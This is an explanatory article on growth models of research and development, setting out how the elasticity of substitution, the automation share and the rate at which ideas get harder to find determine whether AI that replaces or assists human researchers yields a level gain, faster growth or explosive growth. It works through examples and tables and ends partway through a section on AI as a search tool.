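# AI as substitute or complement for human researchers in growth models of R&amp;D

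## How growth models describe research

Growth economics studies why output per person rises over decades and centuries. Since about 1990, much of the field has traced that rise to research, which produces new ideas that firms use to increase each worker's output. Models in this tradition treat research as a production process that turns researchers' work, equipment and existing knowledge into new ideas. Artificial intelligence (AI) might do the researchers' part. If AI can replace human researchers, the supply of research labor no longer depends on how many people a society can raise and train, and growth could speed up a great deal. If AI can only help them, the number of human researchers still limits growth. A few parameters express this difference, and depending on their values, the same kind of model can produce anything from a barely visible rise in growth to explosive growth.

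### The idea production function

Any number of people can use the same idea at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) gives the example that a million workers need a million computers, but programmers have to write the code for a spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, usually written A, rather than on ideas per person. Economists cannot count ideas directly, so they commonly infer A from total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

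The idea production function is the equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research inputs and the existing stock of knowledge. In Jones's version it is

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is research effort, in the simplest case the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplication. When several teams work on the same discovery, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of results. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. An "idea" in this equation is a proportional improvement, such as one per cent more transistors on a chip. When β is above zero, each further one per cent takes more effort than the last.

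Many papers write the same equation with an exponent φ, equal to 1 − β, and put the absolute number of new ideas on the left. This form makes it easier to see that ideas can get harder to find even while old discoveries help today's researchers. That happens whenever φ is between 0 and 1, because the help is then too small to keep proportional progress steady at constant effort.

Growth in such a model depends on growth in research effort. For A to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side must stay constant, so R^λ must rise as fast as A^β. λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of ideas, so ideas grow at λ/β times the rate at which effort grows. If the number of researchers stops rising, growth fades towards zero, because each year's discoveries make the next year's harder and no increase in effort offsets this. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research,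 r, which is roughly the percentage gain in technology from a one per cent rise in cumulative research effort.

Paul Romer's 1990 model and its immediate successors in effect set β to zero, so that a constant number of researchers produced constant growth forever. Under that assumption, more researchers should mean faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the time series of industrial economies contradict this prediction, and modified Romer's model to fit them. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explained that a growing population under Romer's assumption makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially, which did not happen in the twentieth century.

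*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines the question in individual industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. From the same data, Jones derives a β of about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole, assuming λ is 1. These give r values of about 5 and one third, so the returns to research are about fifteen times higher for chips, a very successful technology, than for the economy as a whole. A forecast for AI therefore depends heavily on whether AI research is more like chip research or the economy-wide average.

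The aggregate figure is open to challenge because it treats productivity growth as a count of new ideas. If the link between ideas and output weakened, the data would look the same as if ideas were getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, disputes that ideas are getting harder to find. Models by Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others also avoid the dependence on ever more researchers. In these models, a larger population develops more products, research effort per product stays the same, and growth continues even with a constant population. Jones objected in 1998 that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, growth again accelerates with population size, and if it rises faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth.

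By Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about 20 per cent of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, a better allocation of workers and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue for ever. Twenty years of education, for example, make a researcher more productive than an unskilled worker by a fixed amount, and the next generation gets the same twenty years. AI might not face this limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) sets the number of AI researchers equal to the computing power available to run them, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms and divided by the cost of one copy. All of these can improve year after year. And since research produces better algorithms, ideas can feed back into the supply of researchers. If that feedback is strong enough, the model gives explosive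 growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising so fast that A reaches infinity at a finite date.

### Mixing people and machines

When machines do research alongside people, R combines both inputs, usually through a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other, and in a CES function it is the same at every mix of the two. If researchers' wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing to staff by σ per cent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

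Let M be the amount of AI and P the number of people, each relative to its level at the start, and let s be AI's share of research input at the start. Then

effort = [s × M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × P^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is infinite, the formula becomes a weighted sum and the inputs are perfect substitutes. When σ = 1, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, M^s × P^(1−s), in which each input's share of cost is constant. As σ falls towards zero, effort comes to depend only on the scarcer input.

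An example shows how much this number matters. Suppose AI supplies 30 per cent of research input today, and its input then grows tenfold, or a thousandfold, while the number of human researchers stays the same.

| σ | Total effort, AI × 10 | Total effort, AI × 1,000 | AI's share of cost after × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 3.7 | 301 | 81% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 104 | 58% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.0 | 7.9 | 30% |
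| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 0.2% |

In the top row, AI's 0.3 becomes 3 and the people's 0.7 is unchanged, so the sum is 3.7. With σ at 1, effort is multiplied by 10 to the power 0.3, which is about 2. With σ at 0.5, the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (0.3/10 + 0.7), or 1.37. However much AI is added, this last figure can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.7, about 1.43, so most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase and a further hundredfold increase adds very little.

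The rows of the table differ widely only because the increase in AI input is large. A 1 per cent increase raises effort by 0.3 per cent whatever σ is. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, proves the equivalent result for machines that get better at the tasks they already do. The percentage gain in the rate of progress from a 1 per cent improvement equals the machines' share of research spending, and under complementarity that share shrinks as the machines improve. (Benjamin Jones of Northwestern and Charles Jones of Stanford are different economists.) A modest speed-up from modest tools is therefore weak evidence about σ.

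In this model, a single jump in AI, however large, raises the level of technology but leaves long-run growth unchanged, because ideas get harder to find. In the tenfold case, the idea production function with λ at 1 and β at 3, the values for the whole American economy, shows the growth rate of ideas at first jumping by the factor in the table. As the stock of ideas rises above its old path, further progress becomes harder and the growth rate falls back to where it was. Technology ends up about 55 per cent above its old path with perfect substitutes, 26 per cent with σ at 1, and 11 per cent with σ at 0.5.

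Lasting acceleration requires AI that keeps growing, and σ matters most in this case. Under perfect substitution, total research effort eventually grows as fast as AI. Under Cobb-Douglas, it grows at 30 per cent of AI's growth rate plus 70 per cent of that of human researchers. With σ below 1, its growth rate falls back to that of human researchers, and the acceleration fades.

### Three different questions of substitution

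The phrase "AI substitutes for researchers" covers three separate claims, and an economist can accept one of them while rejecting another.

The main models assume that machines can substitute for people within a single research task, such as writing a piece of analysis code or reading an X-ray diffraction pattern, once machines can do that task. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models a task's output as the sum of the machines' and people's contributions, which makes the two perfect substitutes within a task. The choice between them then depends on cost. In Benjamin Jones's formulation, a laboratory gives a task to a machine when a dollar spent on machine time produces at least as much of that task as a dollar spent on wages.

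In models that split research into tasks, σ measures how well plenty of one task can make up for too little of another. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of matrix inversion. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, and a million extra inversions do not replace a good choice of hypothesis. Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.3. At any value below 1, every task is a potential bottleneck, or weak link, because even with infinite output of all the other tasks, total output is no larger than the output of the one that remains. The model therefore combines perfect substitution within each task with strong complementarity between tasks, so a machine doing a researcher's task well is evidence about substitution within that task but not about σ.

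Economy-wide statistics also combine the two kinds of substitution. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks already automated and also automate more tasks. The economy-wide elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is therefore higher than σ, the elasticity between tasks, and Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the economy-wide elasticity as an upper bound on σ.

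The remaining claim is about whether thinking can replace compute. AI research uses thinking, whether by people or by AI systems, and research compute, the computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI replaces human researchers completely and add AI copies to human labour one for one. Their σ measures how well thinking replaces compute for experiments. There are reasonable arguments for a high σ and for a low one. Abundant thinking could yield better-designed experiments, and more experiments that laboratories can run at small scale. But someone eventually has to test an idea, and a test at the scale of the largest models uses many chips however clever its designer. If σ is below 1, research can stall for lack of chips even when no humans are involved. Whitfill and Wu's estimates fall above or below 1 depending on how they specify the model.

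A value of σ from one of these settings is therefore not evidence about σ in another. A low σ between research tasks is a reason to expect people to hold back progress as long as they do some of the tasks. If σ is low between thinking and compute, the models predict a slowdown even if people no longer do any of the research.

### Autonomy as a share of tasks

Growth models represent an AI system's autonomy as the automation share, the fraction of research tasks that AI or other machines finish without a person. Engineers usually describe autonomy by degrees instead, such as how long a system works alone or how often a person has to step in. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones added the automation share to the idea production function by treating research as a long list of tasks, some of which machines have taken over. Their examples from their own work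 include typing papers, ordering supplies, analysing data and solving mathematical problems.

When the automation share rises, machines take over tasks that people used to do, and those people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. If the machines' share goes from 30 to 65 per cent, the researchers' share halves from 70 to 35 per cent, so the same researchers can put twice as much labour into each task. This differs from the tenfold growth of AI in the worked example, where machines did more work on the tasks they already performed.

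Work that people and AI share is hard to classify in this scheme. Suppose an AI system drafts the code for an analysis and a scientist checks it. A modeller can split the job into two tasks, automated drafting and human checking, or count the whole job as human work. Jones and Tonetti lean towards the split. In their model, a better computer raises productivity only in the computer's own tasks, and people gain only because those tasks complement the ones still done by hand. Benjamin Jones lets tasks be as broad as "collecting and analysing data" or as narrow as one laboratory technique. Two economists could therefore watch the same laboratory and report different automation shares because one divided the work into narrower tasks. Whitfill and Wu avoid the problem by leaving out the automation share and assuming that, from a certain date, AI can do everything a human researcher does.

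### Symbols in the main papers

The papers use different letters for the same quantity and, worse, the same letters for different quantities.

| Work | Symbol for substitution | In terms of σ | Substitution between | Automation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | ρ | σ = 1/(1 − ρ) | research tasks | β |
| Benjamin Jones (2025) | θ | σ = 1/(1 − θ) | research tasks | γ |
| Jones and Tonetti | σ | σ | tasks, in goods and in research | β |
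| Whitfill and Wu | σ | σ | thinking and research compute | none |
| Charles Jones (2021) | none | none | no mixture of inputs | none |

When ρ or θ is negative, σ is below 1; a value of −1, for example, corresponds to σ = 0.5. A value of zero gives the Cobb-Douglas case. The published chapter by Aghion and colleagues misprints ρ as positive where it must be negative for the argument to hold; a copy with Charles Jones's corrections fixes this. In Charles Jones's 2021 paper, σ instead stands for how strongly ideas raise output, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, whereas elsewhere β is the automation share. Benjamin Jones uses γ for the automation share, while Whitfill and Wu use it for the weight on compute.

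## Theory: AI takes over research tasks one by one

Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, going back to machines such as the spinning jenny. Their model of research combines Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of how machines take over tasks with William Baumol's 1967 account of the "cost disease", which explains why the remaining tasks come to matter so much.

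### Zeira's automation and Baumol's cost disease

In Zeira's model, an economy makes its output from many tasks. People do each task until someone automates it, and from then on machines do it. If K is the stock of machines and other capital, L the number of workers and a the share of goods-producing tasks that machines do, output is

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

In the Cobb-Douglas case, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) equals 1. Output per worker then grows in the long run at g/(1 − a), where g is the growth rate of technology, A, and a is the share of tasks that machines do. Growth exceeds g because better technology raises output, some of the extra output is invested in new machines, and those machines raise output again. This effect is stronger when machines do more of the tasks. If A grows by 1 per cent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 per cent when machines do a third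 of the tasks and by 3 per cent when they do two thirds. Capital's share of income equals a, so it also rises with automation.

This prediction does not fit the twentieth-century American economy, which automated a great deal of work while its growth rate and capital's share of income stayed roughly stable. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed that people find new tasks for workers as fast as machines take over the old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead draw on Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while many slowly improving services grow. Once food is cheap, people do not buy proportionally more of it. Their spending moves to whatever is still expensive, and growth then depends on things that are essential and hard to improve.

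In a task model where σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, two forces act on capital's share of income. Each newly automated task raises it, while the falling price of what machines already produce lowers it. In one simulation, machines start with no tasks and take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones every year. The share of tasks automated approaches 100 per cent, but capital's share of income levels off at about a third. Workers keep the other two thirds because the few tasks they still do are essential and everything else has become cheap. Growth stays steady throughout. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, considers this arguably the most reasonable simple account of past automation, and therefore a powerful argument that AI will only continue the same pattern for the foreseeable future.

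### Why automation acts like more labour and thinner capital

To apply the model to research, let b be the automation share, M the amount of machine input and P the number of researchers. One unit of machine input does as much of an automated task as one researcher would. (β keeps its earlier meaning, how fast ideas get harder to find.) Laboratories spread both inputs evenly, so each automated task gets M/b and each human task gets P/(1 − b). Research effort is then

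R = [b × (M/b)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − b) × (P/(1−b))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Aghion and colleagues rearrange this into an ordinary CES function of two quantities, B × M and C × P, where

B = (1/b)^(1/(1−σ)) and C = (1/(1−b))^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is below 1, a higher automation share raises C and lowers B. Automation therefore has the same effect as adding human researchers and removing machines. This is surprising, since one would expect automation to make machines count for more.

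The case of σ at 0.5 makes the reason visible, because the formula then shrinks to

R = 1 / [b²/M + (1 − b)²/P]

Tasks now behave like successive stages of a project. Each stage takes less time the more input it gets, and effort is one divided by the total time. In the earlier example, where the automation share rises from 30 to 65 per cent, researchers have half as many stages, with twice as many people on each, so their part of the time falls to a quarter. Machines have more than twice as many stages and less than half the input for each, so their part becomes 4.7 times as long. This has the same effect on effort as quadrupling the staff and removing nearly four fifths of the machines without further automation. With ten units of machine input per researcher, effort still triples, because the machines' part of the time was very short initially.

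Automating another task raises research output only while each automated task gets more machine input than each human task gets researchers. Beyond that point, laboratories leave some tasks to people even though machines could do them. If σ is above 1, the multipliers move the other way, so automation acts like an increase in machines.

### A one-time rise in the automation share

Suppose the automation share rises once, from 30 to 65 per cent, and stays there. In the research model of Aghion and colleagues, producing goods takes only workers (L) and ideas (A), so output is A × L. Savings pay for research machines (M), which grow in line with output. With no duplication of effort (λ = 1), the idea production function sets the growth rate of A equal to R × A^(−β).

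If σ is below 1, researchers eventually become the only limit on research effort as machines grow more plentiful relative to them. R then approaches C × P, whatever M is. Ideas grow steadily if C × P grows as fast as A^β. Since C jumps once and then stays constant, the long-run growth rate is still the growth rate of researchers divided by β. But the level of technology rises by the factor by which C increased, raised to the power 1/β. If σ is 0.5, C quadruples, and with β at 3.1, close to the estimate for the whole American economy, technology ends up about 56 per cent above its old path.

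When σ = 1, research effort is proportional to M^b × P^(1−b), where M is machines and P is researchers, so more machines always help. For steady growth, β times the growth rate of ideas must equal b times the growth rate of machines plus (1 − b) times the growth rate of researchers. Machines grow at the same rate as output, which is population growth n plus the growth rate of ideas. If the number of researchers also grows at n, ideas grow at n/(β − b), so a higher automation share b permanently raises growth.

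When σ is above 1, researchers are no longer necessary, and research effort eventually depends on machines alone. Aghion and colleagues write that growth then becomes explosive under fairly general conditions, even if automation goes no further. In this version of the model, that happens if β is below 1. If β is above 1, ideas grow at n/(β − 1).

The table applies these formulas to an economy in which population and the number of researchers both grow by 1 per cent a year.

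| σ between research tasks | Long-run growth of ideas with β at 3.1, before and after | Long-run growth of ideas with β at 0.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.32%, then 0.32% | 2%, then 2% |
| 1 | 0.36%, then 0.41% | 5%, then explosive |
| Above 1 | 0.48%, then 0.48% | explosive, then explosive |

The usual summary of the three cases (a level gain, faster growth, an explosion) is therefore accurate only when ideas are fairly easy to find. At the US value of β, long-run growth is under half a per cent in every row. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that automating research alone would not sustain exponential growth at constant population, let alone explosive growth. It could still produce a temporary burst of growth as many machines are added to research.

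In the table, the model does not explode at any σ when β is about 3, the economy-wide estimate. Aghion and colleagues prefer a σ below 1 partly because, with a higher value, ordinary investment would be enough for an explosion without any AI. Given the table's result, the absence of a past explosion is weak evidence about σ unless ideas are much easier to find than the economy-wide estimate implies.

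### Automation that never stops

A single rise in the automation share gives only a level gain when σ is below 1. Continuing automation can do more. Suppose that each year machines take over a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. The human share, 1 − b, then shrinks at rate θ, and C grows at

θ/(1 − σ)

Effort again approaches C × P, which must keep pace with A^β for steady growth, so

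growth of ideas = (growth of C + growth of researchers)/β

Without automation, growth in ideas requires growth in the number of researchers, which is the standard result. Automation adds a second source of growth, because a fixed number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number of people working on each remaining task grows exponentially.

If σ is 0.5, θ is 5 per cent, β is 3.1 and the number of researchers is constant, C grows by 5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 10 per cent a year, and ideas grow by 10 ÷ 3.1, or about 3.2 per cent. Without automation, growth would fade to zero, and keeping it at 3.2 per cent would require doubling the number of researchers every seven years. The automation needed is fairly gradual, with the human share halving about every 14 years and falling to a tenth of its starting value after about 46. If σ is 0.3 instead, ideas grow by only 2.3 per cent a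 year, because the remaining human tasks are worse bottlenecks.

This example fails a condition that Aghion and colleagues give in a footnote. The formula holds only if machine input per researcher grows faster than C, because otherwise machines become the scarce input. They note that the condition holds if β is below 1, but the example has a β of 3.1. Ideas and output grow by 3.2 per cent a year in the example, and so do the machines funded by savings, while C grows by 10 per cent.

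Trammell and Korinek explain that when σ is below 1, progress follows whichever input grows more slowly. If research machines grew by 5 per cent a year, ideas would grow by about 1.6 per cent instead of 3.2. If the machines grew only as fast as output, growth would fade, since each 1 per cent of growth in machines yields only a third of a per cent in ideas. The example therefore needs research machines to grow by more than 10 per cent a year for some reason outside the model. Computing currently exceeds that rate easily. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. It is much less clear whether telescopes, reactors and animal laboratories can grow at anything like 10 per cent.

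The model also takes the rate of automation as given. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that automation proceeds at "just the right rate", and ask whether it would require a growing population if someone had to invent it. Trammell regards the assumed rate as a gap, because the automation of research presumably results from research. For some parameter values, growth becomes explosive rather than steady if ideas drive automation.

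### Full automation and the two types of explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of runaway growth. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the explosive growth described earlier. Neither is a literal forecast, and Trammell remarks that exponential growth forever is presumably impossible too. Economists use the two types to describe when AI should accelerate growth and how sharply.

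A Type I explosion follows if machines do every task in the production of goods while technology improves at a steady rate. Output is then A × K, and it grows at

g + s × A − δ

where s is the share of output invested and δ the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose s is 20 per cent, δ is 5 per cent, and A starts at 0.3 and grows by 2 per cent a year. Output grows by 3 per cent at the start, by 9 per cent after 35 years, when A has doubled, and by 21 per cent after 70.

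If machines instead do every research task while people still produce the goods, the outcome depends on β. Research machines are made from output, and output rises with A, so replacing M by A shows roughly what happens. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(1−β). With β below 1, every discovery speeds up the next one, and A reaches infinity after 1/((1 − β) × initial growth rate) years. With β at 0.5 and initial growth of 2 per cent, that takes 100 years. Growth is 4 per cent in year 50 and 20 per cent in year 90, so most of the acceleration comes near the end. With β above 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and even complete automation of research causes no explosion.

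### An explosion while people still do part of the work

If σ is below 1, one remaining human task is enough to prevent an explosion. In the Cobb-Douglas case it is not. Let machines do a share a of the tasks in producing goods and a share b of those in research, with a constant number of people in each. If output is proportional to A, growth becomes explosive when

b/(1 − a) > β

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, explains the condition as a feedback loop. Better ideas raise output and investment, so a 1 per cent rise in A eventually raises the capital stock by 1/(1 − a) per cent. More capital speeds up research, so a 1 per cent rise in capital eventually raises A by b/β per cent. If the product of these two numbers exceeds 1, each round of the loop adds more than the one before.

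The formal argument rewrites the model in terms of x = A^β and k = K^(1−a). Ignoring constants and wear on machines, x then grows each year by k^(b/(1−a)), and k by x^(1/β). Each variable's growth now depends only on the other variable, so the diminishing returns of each to itself have disappeared. If the product of the two exponents is greater than 1, the system reaches infinity in finite time. Wear on machines does not prevent this, because it grows only in proportion to k. Trammell found and repaired a wrong step in the proof that Aghion and colleagues published in 2019, but the result did not change. The AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced the neater proof given here in reply to a question from Jones in December 2025.

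The amount of automation needed depends on β. If β is 0.5, automating half the tasks in both sectors is more than enough, since the left side of the condition is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, which exceeds 0.5. If β is 3.1, machines would have to do 84 per cent of goods production if they did half of research, and 68 per cent if they did all of it. In this model, a represents capital's share of income, which is now about a third. At that value, the left side is only 1.5 even with research fully automated, well below 3.1.

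But as a approaches 1, the left side exceeds any β. So fully automating both goods production and research always gives a Type II explosion, however hard ideas are to find. Trammell thinks this could have been the main result of the 2019 chapter, which barely states it. The result also shows that, where β is high, automating ordinary production matters at least as much for an explosion as automating research.

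### Obstacles to an explosion

Aghion and colleagues describe several obstacles to these results. Some essential task may remain unautomated, in which case the human input limits growth when σ is below 1. (A later section works out how much research can speed up under that limit.) Research may also run short of discoveries. Economists give two main reasons why ideas get harder to find. The first is that each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. An AI system that can take in far more of the existing knowledge than any person might avoid that burden. The second is that the easiest discoveries come first, and a better researcher, human or AI, does not change what remains to be discovered.

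Even if machines did every task, the tasks that improve slowly would limit total output when σ is below 1, however fast the others improved. The fastest computers became about 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, while power plants improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much more they can improve. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

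The same reasoning applies to an AI system that improves itself. Aghion and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion confined to cognitive tasks. If physical tasks are essential, which they think is uncontroversial, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output explodes only if the superintelligent system also finds ways to keep improving physical work, and a firm physical limit would rule that out. Abundant computing has not sped up growth so far, which supports the view that calculation is a poor substitute for other inputs. This is weaker evidence about machines that could also design the experiments and improve the physical equipment.

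### Could AI slow research down?

In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues argue that AI might even end growth if some steps of innovation need people, because it could remove the incentive to do those steps. In their model, a new general technology appears, and then human researchers develop a product that uses it. The successful developer earns monopoly profits until someone develops the next product. AI makes new general technologies arrive faster, so each product can be replaced sooner, which lowers the reward for human research. They conclude that when general technologies arrive instantly, nobody does the human step and growth drops to zero.

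The disincentive in their appendix model is a reason to expect less human research per opportunity, but the equations do not support the drop to zero. As the waiting time for general technologies disappears, the condition that determines human research becomes that of the standard one-step model, where research can remain profitable. A developer loses the monopoly only when other people complete the next human step, so if hardly anyone did research, a monopoly would last almost forever and the reward for research would be high. Aghion and colleagues also note that if AI can do the human step too, the explosion is possible again.

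### Saving and better machines

In this model, people save a constant share of their income, and those savings fund the machines. In a companion review of Aghion and colleagues, the economist Seth Benzell calls that assumption poorly grounded. In Benzell's models, young workers save part of their wages for retirement. Automation moves income from them to older people who spend it, so investment falls, and in some cases later generations end up poorer. Research would then have fewer machines, which matters most when machines are already the scarce input.

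More importantly, the research model leaves out improvements in machines at tasks they already do. One unit of machine input always does the same amount of a task, and machinery progresses only by taking on new tasks. Aghion and colleagues concede that this is too extreme for the economy as a whole, where the plough gave way to the tractor, the combine harvester and satellite guidance in tasks that were already mechanised. When they add such improvements to their model of goods production, growth stays steady only if progress at old tasks and the automation of new ones happen to balance. Otherwise growth, capital's share of income, or both tend to rise.

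In research, better machines have the same effect as more machines. When σ is below 1 and people are the scarce input, better machines add little. When automation grows faster than the supply of machines, as in the 3.2 per cent example, better machines can provide the missing growth in machine input. A laboratory whose computers double in speed every few years can meet the 10 per cent condition without buying more. Jones and Tonetti include this effect in their model, in which new ideas improve the machines at each task and so also determine which tasks laboratories automate next.

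## Theory: AI as worker, as capital and as tool

Economists model AI's role in research in three main ways. AI can be a worker, so that each copy adds to the number of researchers. It can be capital, which laboratories buy and combine with human labour. Or it can be a tool that raises each scientist's output while people still make the judgements. The choice affects the forecast because a richer economy can buy more machines, but higher income does not increase the population in modern economies.

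### What output can buy

Take the Cobb-Douglas case again, with machines supplying a share b of research input and people the rest. If ideas grow at g and the population at n, the number of researchers grows at n, while machines, which output pays for, grow at n + g. Research effort then grows at n + b × g, and ideas grow at r (the returns to research) times that rate:

g = r × (n + b × g)

The term b × g is the feedback from ideas to research, and it disappears if output cannot buy any of the research input. Solving for g gives r × n/(1 − r × b), provided that r × b is below 1. With the population growing by 1 per cent a year, ideas grow at these rates in the long run:

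| Returns to research (r) | People only (b = 0) | Machines supply a third (b = 1/3) | Machines only (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (estimate for the US economy) | 0.33% | 0.38% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 1.2% | 2% | explosive |

In the top row, even replacing every researcher with machines adds less than 0.2 percentage points to long-run growth. The feedback is strong only when r is near or above 1.

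For most of history, more output also led to more people. Trammell and Korinek cite Michael Kremer's 1993 model of the distant past, in which population grows in proportion to output. More people had more ideas, those ideas made it possible to support more people, and population growth accelerated over about a million years. Machines that do research could restart this feedback.

### AI as a worker

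The simplest equation adds the number of AI copies, N, to the number of human researchers, P:

growth rate of A = (P + N)^λ × A^(−β)

People can still do research in this model, but research can proceed without them, and their share of total effort shrinks towards zero as N grows.

N could become large quickly. Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. With computing capacity doubling every ten months, there would be 320 million virtual researchers about four years later. While the doubling lasted, the growth rate of ideas would tend towards about 28 per cent a year, even with r at one third.

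This faster growth would be temporary, though it could last a long time. Computing capacity cannot for ever grow faster than the economy that builds the chips, and once the two grow at the same rate, growth falls back to the rate in the last column of the table. But information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 per cent of American output, so spending on it could rise a great deal before that limit applies.

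AI workers may also be better than the average new researcher. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research. An AI developer can avoid that decline by copying the most capable model. After correcting for the decline, Ekerdt and Wu estimate r at about 0.6 instead of one third. That value raises long-run growth under full automation from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, but is still too low for an explosion.

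The equation holds only if an AI copy can do everything a researcher does. Counting ten million systems that can reason but can't run a laboratory as ten million researchers overstates their effect.

### AI as capital

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, treat AI as a technology that makes computing equipment more useful to scientists. In their model,

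growth rate of A = M^u × P^v × A^(−β)

where M is research capital and P is scientists. (They write β for u, γ for v and 1 − θ for β.) The exponent u is the percentage by which progress speeds up when capital rises by 1 per cent, and v is the same for scientists. A laboratory that minimises its costs spends a share u/(u + v) of its budget on capital, which is the b of the earlier equation, and u + v plays the part of λ. People stay necessary, since research stops if P is zero, but each of them works with more and more equipment.

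Besiroglu and colleagues prove that growth rises permanently if AI raises u by at least as much as it lowers v. More productive research capital attracts investment, which makes scientists more productive. The extra ideas raise output, part of which is invested in more research capital. Long-run growth is (u + v) × n/(β − u) if u is below β.

To measure the exponents, they collected 151 computer-vision models from papers published between 2012 and 2021. Each model did one of two standard tasks, classifying images or finding objects in them. For each model, they compared its improvement over earlier systems with the computing used to train it and the skill of its research team. They measured skill with a neural network they had trained on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' records.

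In the combined data, a 1 per cent increase in computing is associated with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress, and a 1 per cent increase in skill is associated with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent faster progress. At those values, ten times the computing speeds up progress by 40 to 50 per cent. The estimates for the two tasks imply that a laboratory should spend 29 to 44 per cent of its budget on computing. American universities spend 3 to 20 per cent of their science and engineering research budgets on capital equipment, depending on the field. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that if all research became as capital-intensive as computer vision, productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4 per cent a year, up from an average of 1.2 per cent since 1948.

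Two assumptions produce most of that near-doubling. First, the calculation takes the budget share from the data but keeps v at 0.4, a value from earlier literature, although the paper's own estimates are 0.28 to 0.30. With both exponents at their estimated values and population growth of 1 per cent, the rate that reproduces the paper's figures, the same formula gives only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. Second, the calculation sets β at 0.5, which makes ideas fairly easy to find. With r at one third, a rise in the capital share from 10 to about 36 per cent raises growth from 0.34 to 0.38 per cent.

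The result also depends on σ. If σ were below 1, capital's share of the budget would shrink as computing became plentiful, and the feedback would weaken. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated σ from the same data and found values tightly clustered around 1. They used an approximation that is most accurate near 1, and their computing figures cover only each model's final training run, not the trial runs before it. Their measure of skill has no natural unit, as they acknowledge, which makes v, and therefore the budget share, hard to interpret. Extra computing may also achieve less in much of laboratory science, where data are scarce, than in computer vision, which has plentiful labelled data.

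### AI as a tool

A tool adds nobody to the research staff. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model research as a search for useful combinations of existing ideas. Of the A ideas in the world, a single researcher can draw on A^φ, with φ between 0 and 1. Ten ideas allow about a thousand combinations and twenty allow about a million, most of them worthless. The number of new ideas each year is

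d × P^λ × (2^(q × A^φ) − 1)/q

Here d is researchers' general productivity. The exponent q measures search power. Once the number of possible combinations is large, a 1 per cent increase in that number raises discoveries by about q per cent. As q approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary idea production function, with β equal to 1 − φ.

AI can improve each of these parameters, with different results. Better literature search raises φ, which lowers β and permanently raises growth. If φ goes from 0.5 to 0.6, long-run growth rises by a quarter. A higher d raises only the level of technology. Better prediction of which combinations will work raises q, and its effect depends on whether q stays above zero as knowledge accumulates. In the next table, the number of researchers is constant, φ is 0.5 and d × P^λ is 1.

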